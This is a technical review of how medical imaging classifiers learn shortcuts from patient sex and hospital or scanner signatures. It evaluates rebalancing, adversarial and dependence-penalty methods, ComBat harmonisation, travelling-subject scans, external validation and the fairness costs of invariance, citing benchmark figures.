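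With sex as the attribute, the method raised one type of network's AUROC for distinguishing enlarged hearts from normal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR from 0.87 to 0.92. For effusions in the same collection, two of the three network types did slightly better without the method. Rasal and colleagues credit the gains to the invariance, but some or all of the improvement could come from how the method samples its training data. It draws diagnoses and groups evenly, so sex and diagnosis are unrelated in its training batches, while the standard networks trained on the data without rebalancing. The paper plots how the features are distributed in each group but reports no probe for sex, race or view, so it is unclear how much information the training removed.

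### Splitting the features

Adversarial training discards the attribute. Feature splitting keeps it but confines it to a separate part of the representation. The encoder produces two blocks of features, F_Y for the disease and F_A for the attribute. Each block has its own head, and a penalty D discourages dependence between them:

minimise ½(L_Y + L_A) + λD(F_Y, F_A)

L_A has a plus sign here because the attribute head is supposed to predict the attribute correctly. D can be any of the dependence measures described earlier, such as distance correlation or an estimate of mutual information. After training, the hospital uses only F_Y and the disease head.

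If F_A identifies sex perfectly and F_Y is independent of F_A, then F_Y is independent of sex. If F_A captures only part of the information about sex, the penalty doesn't cover the rest, and some of it can remain in F_Y.

The independence is again marginal, which is a problem when sex and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Suppose half the patients are men, half have an effusion, and 95% are either men with an effusion or women without. Two perfect blocks, with F_Y equal to the diagnosis and F_A equal to sex, would have a distance correlation of 0.9. To lower it, the encoder has to make one block worse at its task. Training therefore damages the features if λ is large and leaves the shortcut in place if λ is small.

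### Rebalancing

Rebalancing removes the association from the training data. The developer either draws images from the rarer combinations of attribute and diagnosis more often or gives each image a weight of

w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

A set of 1,000 images with the 95% pattern contains 475 healthy women, 475 sick men, 25 sick women and 25 healthy men. Each image is weighted by 0.53 if its combination is common and by 10 if it is rare, so each combination counts as 250 images. Sex then no longer predicts the diagnosis, so a classifier gains nothing on average by using sex as a substitute for fluid.

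Rebalancing also ends the conflict between the two kinds of independence. If A and Y are independent in the training data and F ⊥ A given Y, then

P(F | A) = Σ_y P(F | Y = y, A) P(Y = y | A)

= Σ_y P(F | Y = y) P(Y = y) = P(F)

so marginal independence holds too. A perfect effusion detector now satisfies both conditions, and a penalty on marginal dependence no longer counts against it. The implication doesn't run the other way, as the earlier example of a feature that is high only in sick men and healthy women shows.

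At a hospital where men have more effusions, the marginal independence disappears, but the conditional independence remains as long as patients with the same sex and diagnosis have similar images. A developer can therefore rebalance the training data and apply a simple marginal penalty in the hope that the features will be conditionally independent at such a hospital, although the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

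Rebalancing makes the 25 sick women in the example count as much as the 475 healthy ones, so the network may memorise their images or learn their incidental traits. It can't help if a combination of attributes and diagnosis is missing from the data. Two sexes, five age bands, four racial groups and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, many of which would be nearly empty in a collection from one hospital. Rebalancing also removes a reason to use sex but doesn't train the encoder to stop encoding it, so a probe may still find it.

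### The benchmark of Müller and Berens

Müller and Berens compared these approaches on CheXpert, with effusion as the diagnosis and sex as the attribute. They selected training images to follow the 95% pattern. They then tested each network on images in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and on images in which the pattern was reversed, with most effusions in women. They also measured how often a vote among the 30 images with the most similar disease features identified the patient's sex. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

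| Method | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, reversed test | Sex identified from disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
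| Mutual information (MINE) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

In the reversed test, about 90% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC are between a sick woman and a healthy man. The standard network's AUROC of 0.46 means it gave the healthy man the higher score slightly more often than not, so cues to sex affected its scores more than the fluid did.

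Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the loss. Adding a distance correlation penalty raised the AUROC in the reversed test from 0.84 to 0.85, far less than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05). It also lowered the share of patients whose sex could be identified, from 67% to 54%. For effusions, then, the penalty removed more information about sex from the features but did not clearly improve disease detection, which only partly supports Müller and Berens's conclusion that combining the two methods is stronger and more robust than rebalancing alone.

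A second medical experiment gives stronger support for combining rebalancing with distance correlation. The researchers trained networks to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans and applied an artificial filter to most of the scans of diseased eyes. When the test reversed this link between filter and disease, rebalancing alone reached an AUROC of 0.90, with wide variation between runs. Adding distance correlation raised the AUROC to 0.98, with almost no variation.

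Distance correlation on its own barely improved on standard training. It improved much more after rebalancing, probably because marginal independence conflicts with the 95% pattern. The same conflict should have limited the mutual information penalty, but the penalty did very well without rebalancing. It updates its estimator many times for each encoder update, and it trained for 132 passes through the data, compared with 19 for distance correlation. The longer training may have helped, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

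The ranking also depends on the strength of the association. On CheXpert, several methods improved on standard training even at weaker associations of 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%. On the eye scans, clear differences appeared only from about 90%.

An association of 95% is stronger than the link between sex and effusion in any ordinary hospital. Müller and Berens justify it by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. This is reasonable for pooled data, where hospital can nearly determine diagnosis, but such a strong association makes the benchmark a poor guide to how much these methods would help with sex in the original CheXpert. The same COVID-19 work also suggests that controlling one attribute at a time may not be enough, because networks that lose one shortcut can switch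 to another, such as the markers and borders that a hospital adds to its images.

### Why the MMD penalty did poorly

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was the weakest penalty in the benchmark. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distributions of F_Y and F_A, which can match even when the two blocks are completely dependent. The penalty can also be large when the blocks are independent, for instance if F_Y takes the values 0 and 1 while F_A takes the values 0 and 10. Training with it therefore pushes the encoder to give the blocks similar distributions.

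The other results fit this explanation. In the eye scans, the block reserved for the filter should have contained no information about drusen, but with the MMD penalty, drusen could be identified from it in 76% of cases, and in 80% after rebalancing. With distance correlation, the figures were 52% and 51%. In a third experiment, on handwritten digits drawn with thin or thick lines, line thickness could be predicted from the digit block with 72% accuracy under the MMD penalty alone and 98% when rebalancing was added.

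MMD can measure dependence if it compares the right distributions. It can compare real pairs of blocks with mixed pairs, in which F_Y comes from one patient and F_A from another, which is equivalent to the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Without the second block, it can compare the disease features of women with those of men, separately within each diagnosis if the target is conditional independence. The benchmark is therefore evidence against this penalty but not against MMD in general.

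### What remains after training

The networks in the benchmark had only four features, two per block where the features were split, while a typical disease classifier has about a thousand. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that adversarial training removed very little information about sex from a full-sized network. They trained the network on CheXpert to detect oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) or an enlarged heart, using either the ordinary attribute head or the conditional version. New probes trained on the finished features still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95 in every case, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 after standard training. Within each diagnosis, the probes scored between 0.92 and 0.96. They tried eight values of λ and five random starts.

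The fairness measures did not reveal this failure. For oedema, the gap in error rates between the sexes was 3 percentage points with the ordinary attribute head and 7 with the conditional one. In theory, the conditional version should give the smaller gap, but only if training achieves the independence it aims for, and neither version came close to that. A smaller gap after adversarial training is therefore not evidence that training has removed the attribute from the features.

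Other researchers have also recovered attributes after adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) explains this by attribute heads with too little capacity, or by a correlation between the attribute and what the model predicts. In its experiments, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of later probes, but not to chance. Another likely reason attributes remain recoverable is that, in a network with a thousand features, many combinations of features reveal sex, and the attribute head uses only some of them at any moment. The encoder can make that head fail by rearranging the information, and a new probe can then learn the new arrangement.

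CF-Net's age correlation of 0.12 looks much better, but the new age heads used to measure it were trained on fewer than 200 controls in each round of testing. Such heads recovered age almost perfectly from the standard network, so CF-Net clearly removed much of the age information. Probes trained on thousands of people, like Parikh and colleagues', might still recover some of the age information that remains.

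Parikh and colleagues then tried 51 configurations of many methods on oedema, training each once. The table gives the range of results across the settings of some of these methods, using the most successful probe.

| Method | AUROC for oedema | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Fewer features, no penalty | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| Several attribute heads at once | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
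| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| HSIC penalty | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Normalising flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Same output for every patient | 0.500 | 0.502 |

In the second row, passing the features through a narrower layer, with no penalty, lowered the AUROC for sex to as little as 0.554 and reduced accuracy very little. A narrower layer has less room, so the encoder keeps what the disease head uses and drops much of the rest. The MMD and HSIC penalties each met the researchers' strict standard in only one setting, and both settings had just two features. Some of the success of these penalties, and perhaps of those in Müller and Berens's benchmark, may therefore come from the small number of features.

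Linear erasure left sex as easy to detect as before, because the best probes weren't linear. Even a linear probe can mislead if it only tests for the attribute across all patients together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased the linear trace of chest tubes from X-ray features but could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

In their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues used normalising flows, which are invertible networks that can calculate the probability of any set of features. Training can then reduce a calculated difference between the features of women and men, without needing an attribute head to find it. They also removed half of the images of sick women to widen the difference in disease rates between the sexes. For oedema, the strongest conditional version lowered the AUROC for sex within each diagnosis from 0.98 to 0.59,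 while the AUROC for the disease stayed at about 0.83.

The final prediction carried even less information about sex than the features did. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe predicting sex from only the predicted risk of oedema scored 0.61 after standard training and 0.51 after the conditional flow. If a hospital uses only the prediction, the information about sex that remains in the features has little effect on its patients. It matters more if the developer releases the features for others to build on, because a new disease head could learn to use it.

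## Can disease be told apart from scanner and hospital differences?

Researchers can tell disease apart from scanner and hospital differences if each hospital contributes both sick and healthy patients, or if they have outside information about how the disease or the scanner changes an image. No algorithm can separate these effects without at least one of those conditions.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a pooled dataset. Effusions affect 90% of patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. One model detects only which hospital an image came from, and scores every image from the first high and every image from the second low. Another model detects effusions perfectly and responds to nothing else.

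| | Hospital model | Fluid model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for effusion, pooled data | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for effusion, within each hospital | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for effusion, pooled data, if the rates reverse | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for hospital, all patients | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for hospital, within each diagnosis | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The hospital model has an AUROC of 0.90. If we pick a sick and a healthy patient at random, the probability that the sick one comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the model ranks all these pairs correctly. In another 18% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half, so they add 0.09. If the first hospital later has 10% sick patients and the second 90%, the model ranks only 1% of pairs correctly, and its AUROC, including ties, falls to 0.10.

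A hospital probe run on all patients scores 0.90 even on the perfect fluid model, because fluid predicts the hospital well. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis clearly distinguishes the two models, but the comparison relies on the 100 healthy patients at the first hospital and the 100 sick patients at the second.

### Hospitals that do not overlap

If everyone at the first hospital is sick and everyone at the second is healthy, a patient's disease status already determines their hospital, so no feature can add information about it. Conditional independence therefore holds for every feature, even one that only records the scanner. A penalty for violating it would be zero from the start and have no effect.

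Marginal independence fails in the opposite way. Because hospital and diagnosis are now the same variable, features that contain no information about the hospital also contain none about the disease, and a strong enough marginal penalty would reduce the model to guessing.

When every patient at one hospital has the disease and no patient at the other does, neither a better algorithm nor more images from those hospitals can separate the effects of the disease from those of the scanner. Suppose every image from the first hospital has a shadow at the base of the lung and a fine grain, and images from the second have neither. The disease might cause the shadow and the scanner the grain, or the other way round. Both explanations produce the same images and labels, so any algorithm will return the same classifier under both. If that classifier relies on the shadow, it detects the disease under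 the first explanation but only the scanner under the second.

Images from a few healthy patients at the first hospital would make it possible to separate the two, because they would show the grain without the shadow. Outside information would too. A radiologist knows that fluid casts a shadow, and an encoder trained on other hospitals' images may also have learned this. So a network trained on non-overlapping data can still learn something about disease, but no one can confirm that it has from those data alone.

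### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained on a single hospital did about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750), so the high pooled score came mainly from comparing images from different hospitals.

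Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token would still have left enough information to identify the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

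To test whether the difference in disease rates between hospitals caused the network to use hospital-specific cues, Zech and colleagues drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then tested the networks on new patients from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

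| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The rise in the middle column is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

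The difference between 34.2% and 1.2% is partly due to labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, who were sicker, but the program that labelled them also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital therefore affected which patients were in the data, how the images looked and what counted as pneumonia.

Grouping images by hospital can also miss differences between departments. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained only at this hospital could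 still have used the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

In early COVID-19 research, positive and negative X-rays came from almost entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical training set of the time, with 408 positive X-rays taken largely from figures in scientific papers and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a Spanish dataset. Pasting the left-right marker typical of the positive images into other X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The researchers also point out that methods for learning features invariant to the data source can't work here, because source and diagnosis coincide.

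DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks on the Spanish data, and these also did badly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images came from hospitals in the same region. The two groups of images did come from separate archives. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that cropping images to the lungs still left cues to their source that networks could use. It suggests that this might happen because a hospital may keep one X-ray machine on its COVID-19 ward. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. They detected both in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other cues.

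### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathology foundation models convert small patches of a tissue slide into features. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that the features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the patch resembled patches of another cancer type from the same centre.

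Kömen, De Jong and colleagues then built PathoROB, a larger benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, they balanced the data by subsampling and extracted features from 20 foundation models. The benchmark's main score is the robustness index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as measuring whether biology or the medical centre dominates the "neighborhood structure" of the features. The index is high when the patches nearest to a given patch tend to share its tissue type and low when they tend to share its hospital.

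*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a prostate cancer benchmark, cites PathoROB robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between centres didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had sent almost only healthy samples.

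Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, tried to remove the hospital signature without retraining the foundation model. They froze its encoder and trained a small network on top, using gradient reversal to make the hospital harder to identify from the network's features. The task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer in patches from four hospitals. They also tried two alternatives on UNI, a widely used model.

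| Method (UNI features) | AUROC for hospital | AUROC for cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Colour distortion | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Adversarial projection | 0.579 | 0.961 |

Canonical correlation analysis, which maps patches from different hospitals into a shared space, removed information about the cancer along with information about the hospital. The adversarial method's result looks much better. That method also reduced the hospital AUROC for the ten other encoders tested, although the AUROC for Phikon-v2 was still 0.763.

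These figures probably overstate how much hospital information the method removed. Zhang and Luber don't report training a new probe on the finished features, and in other networks new probes have recovered attributes after adversarial training. The cancers were also easy cases, because the researchers kept only patches that another foundation model, CONCH, had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The sample started from only 80 slides, all from White women aged 60 to 79, which helps to control for differences between patients but makes it narrow. Training and testing used different slides from the same hospitals, so these results don't measure performance at a new hospital. Zhang (2026) reports in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* that the approach also improves the robustness index and works particularly well for unseen hospitals.

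### ComBat

Harmonisation adjusts measurements so that they look as if they all came from one scanner. The simplest version subtracts each hospital's average features. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) did this with slides of stomach tissue, and the accuracy of a hospital classifier fell from 0.910 to 0.709. Always guessing the largest hospital would give 0.52. Methods that also equalised how the features vary together reduced the hospital classifier's accuracy to below 0.60, but the slide classifier did slightly worse with them than with subtraction alone.

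ComBat, the most popular harmonisation method for brain MRI, comes from genomics, where laboratories process samples in batches. It adjusts both the average and the spread of each feature. As *Disrupted Brain Hierarchical Organization in Alzheimer's Disease Progression* explains, the method fits a linear model with terms for the scanner and for the biological variables that researchers want to keep. With diagnosis as the only such variable, the model for feature j of patient i at hospital a is

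Fᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼYᵢ + γₐⱼ + δₐⱼεᵢⱼ

Here αⱼ is the feature's baseline, βⱼ is the effect of the disease, γₐⱼ is the amount by which the hospital shifts the feature, δₐⱼ is the factor by which it stretches the spread, and εᵢⱼ is what remains. ComBat then removes the shift and the stretch and puts the disease effect back:

F̃ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼYᵢ + (Fᵢⱼ − αⱼ − βⱼYᵢ − γₐⱼ) / δₐⱼ

Ten patients are too few to estimate a hospital's shift well, so ComBat uses empirical Bayes to pull the estimate for each feature towards the hospital's typical shift across all features.

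The βⱼYᵢ term matters a great deal when disease rates differ between hospitals. In the two-hospital example, suppose a feature equals 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, whatever the scanner. Its average is 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.1 at the second. Without the diagnosis in the model, ComBat treats the whole difference as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 0.5. A sick patient at the first hospital now has a value of 0.6 and a healthy patient at the second has 0.4. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, and in real data noise would hide much of what is left. With the diagnosis included, ComBat compares patients who have the same diagnosis, detects no difference between hospitals and leaves the feature unchanged.

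Studies that compare patients with healthy people therefore usually set ComBat to preserve differences linked to diagnosis. *A multi-site study on sex differences in cortical thickness*, for example, harmonised scans from four centres while preserving differences linked to Parkinson's status, sex, age and years of education. This works only if at least one hospital scanned both patients and healthy people. If all the patients come from one hospital and all the healthy people from another, the regression can estimate the sum of the disease effect and the hospital shift but cannot separate them.

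### Leaking the diagnosis

Preserving the diagnosis is reasonable when measuring a group difference, but it is risky when testing a classifier, because the formula for F̃ contains Yᵢ, the answer the classifier is supposed to predict.

Suppose a hospital's scanner doubles the spread of a feature (δ = 2) without shifting it, and the feature averages 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. A test patient has a value of 0.5, which favors neither diagnosis. ComBat returns 1 + (0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75 if the patient is recorded as sick and 0 + 0.5/2 = 0.25 if the patient is recorded as healthy. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will therefore match the recorded diagnosis in both cases, even though the image is the same.

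Diagnoses can also leak less directly. If researchers harmonise the whole collection before dividing it into training and test patients, the test patients' diagnoses help to determine β, γ and δ for everyone. Leaving the diagnosis out of the harmonisation stops both leaks, but the test patients' images still influence the correction. That makes the test easier than real use, where patients arrive one at a time.

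The safer procedure is to estimate all the constants from training patients, fix them, and correct test patients with a formula that doesn't use their diagnoses. This leaves a new hospital without a γ or δ. A developer can estimate them from a sample of its patients, but if those patients haven't been diagnosed yet, the hospital's average will again mix the scanner's effect with the local disease rate.

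ComBat has had mixed results on pathology features. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained classifiers on datasets in which the association between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to total, then tested them on data with no association. For the foundation model CONCH, ComBat changed the average robustness score from 85.0 to 84.0 with one type of classifier and from 81.4 to 81.7 with another. The changes were larger on some individual collections. With the second type of classifier, ComBat raised the score by 7.8 points on a collection of lymph node slides and lowered it by 4.4 points on a collection of breast cancers.

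### Learned harmonisation for MRI

ComBat corrects each measurement, such as the thickness of a brain region, separately. CovBat refines ComBat by also adjusting how the measurements vary together. Later methods use neural networks, which can work on the images themselves and remove more complicated scanner effects.

In *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization*, Moyer and colleagues (2020) train an encoder to compress a scan into a code that carries as little information as possible about the scanner. A decoder then reconstructs the scan from the code and a scanner label. Changing the label gives an estimate of how the same brain would look on another machine, and training doesn't require anyone to have been scanned twice. In *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, Dinsdale and colleagues (2021) change the features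 of a network trained for a particular task rather than the image. They alternate between training a classifier to recognise the scanner and adjusting the encoder until that classifier gives every scanner the same probability.

Both aim for marginal independence, so they also remove some of the disease signal if one scanner's patients are sicker.

*DeepComBat* builds ComBat's statistical approach into a neural network. The paper tests the method on cortical thickness in 663 people from a large Alzheimer's study, with Siemens scanners as one batch and all other makes as the second. It reports that the method preserved biological information while leaving less trace of the batch than ComBat, CovBat and two other neural methods. Two batches are an easy case, though, because scanners from one manufacturer also differ between hospitals.

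Evidence from routine hospital scans is less encouraging. Leming, Das and Im trained ten networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in 17,076 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital while hiding 11 variables, including age, sex and several scanner settings (*Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, 2023). Among age-matched patients on whom the ten networks agreed strongly, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 68.4% for ten ordinary networks.

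But the two figures describe different groups of people, because the adversarial networks agreed strongly on 706 people and the ordinary ones on 1,238. On all 3,948 people, both sets of networks had an accuracy of 57.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A method that abstains when it is likely to be wrong could still be valuable, but a fair comparison would let both sets abstain equally often.

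### Scanning the same patient twice

Repeat scans supply the information that pooled data lack. If the same person lies in two scanners within a few days, the disease, age and anatomy are the same in both images, and under ComBat's model the disease term cancels:

F(scanner 1) − F(scanner 2) = γ₁ − γ₂ + noise

MRI researchers call volunteers who are scanned on more than one machine travelling subjects. Their scans can separate disease from scanner effects even when all the patients with the disease were scanned on one machine and all those without it on another. If the images of the patients with the disease all have both a shadow and a grain, the original data can't show which comes from the disease. But if the grain disappears and the shadow stays when one of these patients is scanned on the other machine, the grain comes from the scanner.

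A small number of travellers can be enough. If the difference between two scanners' measurements of hippocampal volume varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.1 ml, 25 people are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.04 ml. Sources disagree on whether the travelling-subject method works better than ComBat. *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory* notes that the method's developers found it more effective in certain cases, while the Alzheimer's study that describes ComBat's formula cites the comparison as favouring ComBat.

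Travelling subjects are often healthy volunteers, so their scans can't show how a machine renders a tumour. Repeating an X-ray or CT scan also exposes them to radiation without a medical reason. A hospital may need to repeat the scans after it updates its scanner software.

Glass slides are easier to move between scanners than patients are. The PLISM collection contains images of the same tissue under several combinations of stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to retrain pathology foundation models so that a piece of tissue gets similar features whichever machine scanned it. Every model's PathoROB robustness index rose, by between 0.048 and 0.366, to close to 0.9. On one of PathoROB's collections, patches with similar features were slightly less likely than before to share a tissue class.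 This is some of the best evidence that researchers can reduce a hospital signature while losing little biological information, because the training pairs show the effect of staining and scanning directly and PathoROB tests the models on other slides.

### Matched sampling

Matching is cheaper because it uses data that hospitals already have. Researchers choose patients so that the diagnosis is equally common at every hospital, and often match on age and sex too. In one of Zech and colleagues' five training sets, the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals. Only the network trained on that set did about equally well at those two hospitals and in Indiana.

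Balancing the sample discards data. In the example with 90% and 10%, a balanced sample can include at most 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from each hospital, or 400 of the original 2,000. With rates of 99% and 1%, only 40 would remain. Leming and colleagues turned to adversarial training partly because their earlier matched datasets shrank with each variable they matched on. Researchers also can't match on something they haven't recorded, such as an archive that inverts one department's images.

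### Testing on a hospital left out of training

Neither matching nor harmonisation guarantees that a model has stopped using the hospital to predict disease, so researchers test it on a hospital that was not in its training data. In leave-one-hospital-out testing, they train on all the hospitals except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each hospital. Data from the left-out hospital must not be used for harmonisation, for choosing the strength of a penalty or for deciding when to stop training. Researchers should also compute the AUROC separately for each hospital, because pooling the test scores would again compare patients from different hospitals, which is how the hospital model reached an AUROC of 0.90.

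When a model is trained on all hospitals but one and tested on the one left out, the number of hospitals matters more than the number of patients. Three hospitals give only three results, however many images each one has, and that is too few to estimate reliably how much a fourth might differ. The test is impossible with two hospitals if one has only sick patients and the other only healthy ones, because the model would train on just one of those groups.

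A good result at a new hospital also doesn't prove that the model detects disease, because some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both of their datasets, so these cues could explain part of the performance that remained on new data. Finding such widespread shortcuts requires tests within groups, such as patients without tubes, because a test at a new hospital exposes only the cues specific to the training hospitals.

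Many researchers don't run even the basic test, independent external validation. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm such validation in only 173.

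## What does invariance cost when groups differ in disease?

Petersen and colleagues argue that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair medical imaging model, and that enforcing them is likely to make the model worse for every group. Invariant features are not necessary for equal error rates, because the disease head can give zero weight to a feature that reveals sex. The rest of the argument depends on how the groups differ. One group may have the disease more often, have it more severely or be harder to image.

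### Prevalence

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier flags the same share of patients in two groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them. A group's error rate here is the share of all its patients whom the classifier misclassifies, counting both missed disease and false alarms.

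The proof is short for the earlier example, in which 10% of women and 30% of men have an effusion. Suppose the classifier flags a share q of each sex. If q is above 10%, it flags more women than are sick, so at least q − 10% of women are false alarms. If q is below 10%, it misses at least 10% − q of them. The same reasoning applies to men, so

women's error rate ≥ |q − 0.10|

men's error rate ≥ |0.30 − q|

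sum ≥ |q − 0.10| + |0.30 − q| ≥ 0.20

The last step holds because the distances from q to 0.10 and to 0.30 can't add up to less than the distance between those two numbers. The error rates therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, and at least one sex has an error rate of 10% or more. A better encoder or more data can't help, because the proof uses only the share of patients flagged. These are the best possible results for 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

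| Share flagged | Errors among women | Errors among men |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 200 missed effusions |
| 20% | 100 false alarms | 100 missed effusions |
| 30% | 200 false alarms | None |

In the middle row, the classifier has an error rate of 10% for both sexes, but it misses a third of the sick men and none of the sick women. Parikh and colleagues likewise conclude that removing demographic information creates systematic differences in error rates when prevalence differs.

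The bound is low for many real differences between groups. For White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, whose rates of effusion labels differ by 11 points, the two error rates would have to add up to at least 11 points, and many classifiers make more errors than that anyway. But equal flagging can add many more errors to an imperfect classifier than the bound suggests. Take one that flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity) in both sexes. Its error rates add up to 20 points, and it flags 180 of the women and 340 of the men. A developer who has only these yes-or-no answers can equalise the flags with the fewest added errors by clearing 160 of the flagged men at random. About 127 of those men would have an effusion, and sensitivity for men would fall from 90% to 48%.

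The conflict grows with the number of diseases. With ten unrelated diseases that each affect 10% of women and 30% of men, the best guess of a patient's sex from the true diagnoses is right 79% of the time, up from 60% with one disease. A perfect classifier for all ten would therefore reveal sex fairly well, even though it detects only disease. Petersen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They say the problem also affects models that outline organs, because organs vary in size and shape with age and sex. They accept that equal positive rates may be a reasonable aim when a hospital distributes a scarce resource, but say this is not usually so when it makes a diagnosis.

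### Calibration

Conditional independence doesn't force these errors, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. For an imperfect classifier, however, the same result means different things in the two groups. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the results for 1,000 women and 1,000 men are

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an effusion | 90 | 270 |
| Flagged, without | 90 | 70 |
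| Chance of an effusion if flagged | 50% | 79% |
| Chance of an effusion if not flagged | 1.2% | 4.5% |

A doctor who treated every flagged patient alike would be treating a coin toss in women and a probable effusion in men.

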